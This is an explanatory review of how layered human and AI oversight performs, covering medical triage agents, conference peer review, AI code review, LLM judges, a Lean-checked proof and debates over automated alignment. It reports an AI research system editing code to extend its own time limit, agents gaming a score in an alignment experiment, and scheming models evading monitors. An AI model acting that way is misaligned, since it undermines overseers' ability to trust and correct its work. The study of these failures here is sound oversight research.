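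This is less odd than it sounds, because the number measures an agent's confidence in its risk rating. An agent that is 95% sure a dose could kill the patient has a good reason to call a doctor. A rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have kept many of these cases from reaching a person. Cases in which an agent is wrongly confident that the risk is low are more worrying, because neither its confidence nor its risk rating would lead it to escalate. Kim and colleagues don't report how common these cases are.

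Six doctors tested the system on 20 written triage cases. They first decided each case alone, and were right 51.8% of the time on average, then reviewed the system's reasoning. The system was right in 8 cases without their feedback and 12 with it. The feedback fixed four mistakes and introduced none. If each change were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, all four would be fixes one time in 16.

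The doctors disagreed about how well the system had done. Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the doctors all give each case the same rating and near 0 if their ratings show no shared pattern across cases. It was 0.61 for whether human oversight was necessary, 0.26 for whether the recommendation was appropriate, and −0.10 for confidence that the system had addressed the risks. These figures are for the average of all six doctors' ratings. For a single doctor, the 0.61 would fall to about 0.21, so a hospital that put one doctor at the top layer of review would get a much less repeatable judgement.

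### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviews papers through a hierarchy of people. At least three reviewers usually assess each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. In 2021, senior area chairs also oversaw the area chairs. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers had two separate committees each judge the same submissions, about 10% of the total. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second. The kappa values in the table are calculated from the counts in these papers.

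| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. Acceptances were much more arbitrary, since each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. The 2021 figures count as agreements 118 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews came back. Without those papers, disagreement rises to 26.6%.

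The number of submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but agreement hardly changed. Stricter selection would have made the results more arbitrary. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers that a committee recommended for special presentation, one committee would have chosen 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common. They would have disagreed on 5.4% of all papers, close to the 5.9% expected by chance.

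In 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. An observer who saw only one committee would have taken its unanimity as strong evidence that its decision was correct.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs to explain the disagreements and received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. A second committee is clearly valuable in those cases, but on a borderline paper it mostly adds another opinion.

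Reviewers could also escalate a paper by flagging it for ethics review. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Whether a paper got extra scrutiny therefore depended heavily on which committee reviewed it.

Cortes and Lawrence used the 2014 scores to estimate how much of the disagreement came from individual opinion. They split each score into three parts:

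score = f + b + ε

Here f is the part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, b is the reviewer's general leniency, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Apart from leniency, shared judgement and individual opinion each explained about half of the variation. If individual opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers' scores should have produced a correlation of about 0.75 between the two committees, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, in which case their shared judgement partly reflected the committee's view rather than the paper's quality.

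Discussion barely increased agreement between the two committees. In 2021, the correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end, after authors had replied and reviewers had talked.

Cortes and Lawrence also looked up citations seven years after the conference. They found no correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers. Reviewers therefore seem better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

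These experiments compare two hierarchies, not the levels within one, so they don't show how often area chairs overruled reviewers. They also don't show whether committees disagreed more about complicated papers. But adding experienced people above the reviewers was evidently not enough to make the final decisions reproducible.

### AI agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society to describe how people check AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. The team gives agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis, making a plot or updating a results file. Nobody watches the agents as they work. Afterwards, biologists and computer scientists examine the results, the logs and the record of each agent's steps.

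Some results looked fine until the team examined how the agent had reached them. The agent had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or relied on a flawed reference. Sometimes the instructions were at fault because they had changed what the task was testing.

Passi and Singh argue that a result is scientifically useful only if the method behind it is acceptable. They cite an automated research system from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished experiment would not have known about this attempt.

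According to Passi and Singh, overseers need to know what the agent can do and be able to see what it is doing, control it and intervene in time. A pause button doesn't help much if the overseer can't tell when to press it. They also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee in one respect, because people become complacent when failures are rare. The fieldwork describes real oversight in detail, but it covers one laboratory and doesn't measure how often overseers agreed.

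### AI review of AI-written code

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million AI-written pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI had reviewed at least 8.8% of them. In 84% of those cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. This makes shared errors more likely, although one product can use several models.

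Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) tracked human reviews, which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, they found that most AI-written pull requests in their data got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. When people took part, they often told an agent what to do next instead of assessing the code themselves, so counting human comments can overstate human oversight. Human review also seems to take more work when the code is AI-written. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

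At OpenAI, code authors can act on the AI reviewer's comments or ignore them. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of comments on code written entirely by AI led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this, since the same underlying model both writes and reviews the code, but the bugs in AI-written code may also be harder to find.

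OpenAI designed the reviewer to stay silent about findings that aren't worth a person's time. A comment is worthwhile if

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm > 0

where each C is a cost. Suppose catching a bug saves 100 minutes, a false alarm does 10 minutes' worth of damage, and checking the comment takes 5 minutes. The reviewer should then comment if it is at least 14% sure. If checking takes 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 36%. A reviewer that follows this rule will therefore pass on fewer doubtful findings about complicated code, and the person above it won't know what it left out.

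One team at OpenAI went further and made human review optional. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a product with about a million lines of code, all written by AI. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests over five months. The agent reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews and revised the code until all of them approved it. Because the work wasn't finished until the reviewers agreed, their agreement is weak evidence of the code's quality.

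The agents also copied poor patterns already in the code. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, then they wrote their standards into rules and had agents look for violations. People can check most of the resulting fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo reports that the product works and has hundreds of internal users, but gives no error rate and doesn't know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

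Several kinds of review can all miss the same fault. In April 2026, Anthropic described a bug in its coding agent, Claude Code, that had passed multiple human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by its own staff. The bug involved an interaction between three parts of the system and appeared only in sessions that had been idle for some time. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the company took over a week to find and confirm the cause. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, but such failures are to be expected when a fault is hard to detect at every layer of review.

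An AI reviewer can also be right without improving the code. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a simulation in which one agent wrote code, a second reviewed it and a third made the fixes. The average score did not change significantly. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but a weaker fixing agent sometimes changed more than the review called for and broke working code.

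A rule requiring human approval can fail because GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* therefore advises companies to require approval from named people.

### How a tired reviewer lets more through

Sending every case to a person looks like the safest policy, but a person who reviews hundreds of routine requests may start approving them without reading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled this for coding agents that need permission to take risky actions. A guard, which is a program that scores each action for risk, either allows the action or escalates it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of judging the ℓth escalated action correctly is

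r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%.

Suppose C is 25, and 10 of 100 actions are dangerous. If the guard escalates the 40 riskiest-looking actions, including 9 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer misses about 6% of those 9 on average. Together with the one the guard allowed, about 1.5 dangerous actions get through. If the guard escalates all 100, the reviewer misses about 44% of the dangerous actions, so about 4.4 get through.

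Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, two-thirds of them labeled as needing approval or blocking. The table shows the share of these dangerous actions that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
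| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model and don't measure how real people behave. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to data, and the formula includes no recovery after a break. Real reviewers also make mistakes when they are fresh. One person labeled the set of actions, which was small and deliberately difficult. Turan also reports a kappa of 0.52 for agreement on which actions are risky, but that figure comes from a language model playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk.

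The model also leaves out long-term loss of skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* predicts this loss when AI takes over the work that keeps reviewers in practice.

The advantage of escalating fewer actions also depends on the guard being good enough at recognizing safe ones. In Turan's model, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions. If the guard chose which actions to escalate at random, each additional escalation would still add some chance of catching a dangerous one, so escalating everything would be best.

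## What the findings imply for the design of oversight

A company that can't have people read everything must choose how many levels of review to use, who or what works at each level, and which cases reach a person. Researchers have proposed several ways to make these choices, each of which addresses only some kinds of error.

### Adding a level only if it fixes more than it breaks

The games between models suggest setting the number of levels by how often overseers succeed at each step. A similar test works for ordinary review. Suppose the existing levels are right with probability a. A new overseer corrects a share g of their wrong verdicts but overturns a share h of their right ones. The new level raises accuracy only if

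g / h > a / (1 − a)

If the existing levels are right 90% of the time, a new overseer improves accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one. At 98%, the ratio has to exceed 49. Accurate levels are therefore hard to improve on. This fits the experiments with critiques, in which the first critique brought most of the gain and the third brought little or none.

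Nobody can measure g and h without knowing the right verdicts. Developers can plant errors in finished work or use tasks with known answers, but an overseer who does well on these tests may do worse on longer or vaguer tasks. The best number of levels may also change as models improve, as it did in the code game.

### Making overseers differ

Overseers who err on different cases can catch each other's mistakes. Using models from different companies does not ensure that they err on different cases. The panel of nine models from seven families was worth only about two independent votes, and replacing a judge with a differently trained but less accurate one can even increase the number of errors the judges share.

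Giving overseers different information can help more than adding overseers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a monitor reading an AI system's internal record must give the same verdict on any two runs that leave exactly the same record. If only one of those runs has drifted from its goal, the monitor will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

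Their example is an invented reference in a paper's bibliography. It can look just like a real one, so reading the paper carefully won't expose it, but searching the literature will. Li and colleagues cite a finding that early in 2026 about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist.

The proof rules out only a monitor that is right in every possible case. Most faulty runs probably leave some trace in the record, so a monitor that reads only the record could still catch many of them. Experts and a judge model agreed less about research reports when they checked different claims. A company that gives its overseers different evidence should therefore expect more disagreement, and shouldn't take it as a sign that the overseers have become worse.

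### Escalating uncertain cases

Passing only the uncertain or disputed cases upward saves expert time. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee to this arrangement. A cheap judge model decides which of two texts is better. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model decides, and if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

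To estimate a judge's confidence, the researchers prompt it to imitate several human annotators, using examples of earlier choices. If the imitated annotators disagree, confidence is low. The researchers then set the threshold for each judge:

1. People and the judge compare the same few hundred pairs of texts.
2. Starting from a very high threshold, the researchers count how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. From this count they calculate an upper confidence limit for the true rate of disagreement.
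3. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the limit exceeds the rate they are willing to accept.

Suppose they accept 10% disagreement and want to be 90% sure of staying below it. A judge that disagrees with people on 6 of 100 pairs fails, because the upper limit is just over 10%. A judge that disagrees on 12 of 200 pairs has the same observed rate but passes, because the limit is about 8.8%. In general, if α is the acceptable rate of disagreement and λ the threshold, the method ensures that

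P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of failure (10% in this example).

Jung and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. They repeated each test on 1,000 random divisions of the data, with a target of 90% agreement for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries: pairs judged | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chatbots: pairs judged | Chatbots: runs that met the target |
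|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence exceeds the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Three judges with calibrated thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The guarantee held, but the system gave no verdict on 44% of the summary pairs and 37% of the chatbot answer pairs. Someone has to judge these pairs or leave them undecided, and a reviewer who gets too many cases becomes less reliable. People also disagreed more about the skipped pairs. On average, 81.5% sided with the majority on them, compared with 90.2% on the pairs the system judged.

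The proof assumes that new cases come from the same source as the ones people labeled. When the researchers set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. But switching chatbots is a much smaller change than moving from answers people can judge to answers they can't.

The guarantee also covers the judge's agreement with people, not its accuracy. If people and the judge both prefer a confident wrong answer, that counts as a success in the calibration.

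Escalating only disagreements between judges has the same weakness. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time, and a higher overseer who is always right decides the cases where they disagree.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Cases escalated | Wrong verdicts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 16.8% |

As the judges' errors overlap more, the higher overseer receives fewer cases and more errors get through. A manager who saw only the falling number of escalations might think the judges had improved. Checking a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree would reveal the problem, provided the checker can recognize the errors. With a correlation of 0.4 between the judges' errors, about 13 of every 100 verdicts they agree on are wrong.

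### How many human labels a judge can save

Audits like this need correct verdicts from outside the panel, and experts are expensive. Developers therefore often have a judge model score many outputs and experts score a small sample of them. They use the sample to estimate the judge's bias, then subtract it from the judge's overall score. If the judge accepts 80% of all the answers, and on the sample the judge accepts 82% while experts accept 76%, the estimated bias is 6 percentage points and the corrected score is 74%.

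Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert labels any unbiased correction of this kind can save. Each answer gets a score of 1 or 0 from the experts and another from the judge, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores. However many verdicts the judge gives, they can increase the value of the expert labels by at most a factor of

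τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case τ is at most 2, so a judge no better than the model it evaluates can save at most half the expert labels.

The saving can be far smaller. In an invented example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 40% of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the experts on 85% of answers. But it rejects 90 right answers and only 40 wrong ones, so a rejection is weak evidence of an error. Here τ is about 1.08, which means that even with unlimited verdicts from this judge, 1,000 expert labels are worth at most about 1,080 expert labels used alone.

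In experiments on multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4, Claude Sonnet or Llama 3 70B as a judge saved more than half the labels only when the model being judged was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using GPT-4 to judge chatbot answers never saved more than half.

Scoring models against a judge's answers instead of expert labels can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Two models also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, one model gets 5 right and the other gets 15. Marked against the judge's answers, each model loses a point for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the model with 85 right answers scores 95 and the model with 95 right answers scores 85.

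Dorner and colleagues also object to letting judges skip cases, as Jung and colleagues' method does. If a judge mostly skips the questions on which a model does badly, the model's score on the remaining questions will be too high.

The limit on how many expert labels a judge can save doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most common correction method can make each expert label worth up to four used without the judge. The limit also concerns a model's average score, so a judge that saves few labels may still find individual faults that a person would have missed. It assumes, too, that the developer knows nothing in advance about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of true and false positives in its estimate. Reliable bounds on those rates might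 save more labels, but the developer needs evidence for the bounds, which will often require more labels.

### A proof checker as an outside anchor

The standard outside the hierarchy can be a computer check instead of a person. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

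No one could have read that much, yet the proof had a trusted verdict within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
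3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it.

In the earlier calculations, full agreement between two careful reviewers was already rare at 100 steps. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a checker on a far longer proof, covering the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that its main results depend on. A reviewer who made one random mistake per million declarations would have a 77% chance of making at least one while reviewing them all.

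A proof checker follows fixed rules and doesn't get tired, so a longer proof takes more computing time but adds hardly any doubt. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker finished in under 28 minutes.

A checker can still have a bug that makes it accept a false proof every time. Lean had such a bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Running the same checker again wouldn't reveal the bug, so the communities used checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. As overseers, these checkers differ in method much more than two language models do.

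People still had to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some known exceptions, has a real part of 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have tailored the statement to the proof.

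Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis, for which it supplies three of the statements itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that in two of them it matters whether a condition is "greater than 0" or "at least 0", because some of the functions have zeros exactly at that boundary. Someone has to read about twenty lines very carefully, but doesn't have to do the same for the other 17 million.

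This last check can fail even when the code is valid. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with Lean code. According to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

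Few tasks can be checked by formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Programmers can prove that some code meets a specification, but the specification may leave out something users need, and nobody has a formal definition of a good legal opinion or a trustworthy AI. Even when a proof is certified, people may not understand it. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to one such proof, written with the help of three AI models, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

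### Splitting tasks and combining the evidence

If a task has no formal definition of success, overseers can at least split it into parts that are easier to check. This worked well for proofs of inequalities, but it failed on the deception tests, where the AI that split the task left out the question that mattered.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even when a task is split well, combining the results is still a problem. The paper considers a company whose AI agents study whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. The company has to combine many studies into one estimate of the probability that the model is scheming. Each study involves judgement calls that experts may get wrong, such as how much a laboratory test reveals about real-world behavior.

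Existing methods such as debate and recursive reward modeling rely on a person judging each part correctly and on the parts being simple to combine, as in a deductive argument. But the studies are uncertain, and their errors are correlated because the agents share training data, the reviewers share biases, and many studies share assumptions.

In a hypothetical example, a company initially believes there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming. Ten studies then find no sign of scheming, a result that is twice as likely in each study if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

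Suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption about how models behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model would pass the tests as easily as an honest one. After the ten studies, the probability of scheming is about 9%, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would barely change it. A single study that didn't depend on the assumption would lower it to about 5%.

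The overall estimate can be wrong even if nobody makes a mistake in any individual study. Overseers could check all ten studies, agree on every one and still be far too confident in the estimate.

The company can have overseers examine the shared assumption as a separate claim, but this only works for assumptions someone has noticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using Bayesian networks, as safety engineers do, to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but warns that some of the links will be unknown. Relying on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses them, the company has to trust the agent's judgement.

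Prover-estimator debate may come closer to what is needed because it works with probabilities, but the debater who estimates them would presumably also have to learn how the subclaims depend on each other. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it doesn't show how closely the errors in real safety studies are linked.

### Bootstrapping and human anchors

Some researchers expect AI to take over most of the work of oversight. In their bootstrapping plan, each model helps to align the next, slightly stronger one, and people do a smaller share of the work at each step. Supporters can argue that people won't be able to follow the work of much stronger models, and that small steps give each overseer a manageable task.

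Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) offers some evidence. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. Their score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

(trained strong model − weak model) / (best possible strong model − weak model)

Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. After another five days and $18,000 in costs, the agents reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents hadn't worked on. Giving each agent a different starting point helped, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

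The same experiment also illustrates the risks. The agents' best method produced no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also gamed the score. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model's labels. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result. Anthropic chose the problem because every method could be checked against correct answers, which most alignment research lacks. It concludes that human oversight remains essential.

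*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises a more general objection to the plan. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a company that wrongly judges a powerful model to be safe may find out only after releasing it. By then, the model may already have helped assess its successor. This can happen even if the agents don't sabotage anything, because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss.

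Li and colleagues defend the other position, that human judgement has to remain the anchor. Their claim is narrower than it may sound, because they accept that machines can do routine checking once people have validated the checks. They also give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. If each unit of work is correct with a probability of at least p, and a stretch of work should be free of errors with a probability of at least t, the longest allowed stretch is

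L = ln t / ln p

rounded down. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, this means a check every 13 units.

By their own numbers, the case for frequent checks depends heavily on assumptions. If each check repairs an error 99% of the time, the risk that at least one of eight checks in a 100-unit task leaves an error is at most 3.8%, compared with 1.0% for a single check at the end. Frequent checks make sense if some errors are irreversible, or if long stretches of work are harder to check. If the final check repaired only 95% of errors, for example, its risk would rise to about 5%.

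The proof about identical records shows that some information has to come from outside the system, but a literature search or a proof checker can supply it instead of a person. Li and colleagues' case for involving people rests on authority. If an AI system serves human purposes, people or their institutions have to decide what those purposes are and when to change them. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected the argument.

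A supporter of bootstrapping can accept all of this and still leave most of the checking to AI. Supporters and critics disagree about whether people who can no longer follow the checks would know that a system still pursues the goal they set. They would know if the goal were to settle the Riemann hypothesis, because a few lines define success, but an instruction such as "make the next model safe" has no comparable definition.

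Human judgement is also an imperfect basis for oversight. People in the experiments often accepted wrong answers from AI. Doctors disagreed with one another about difficult cases, and so did conference reviewers. Giving people the final say establishes who is responsible but doesn't ensure that their verdicts are correct.

Researchers can test part of this dispute. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* proposes giving nonexperts tasks that only experts can judge, and giving AI agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. In both cases the researchers would know the right answer and could measure how well a method of oversight works without it.
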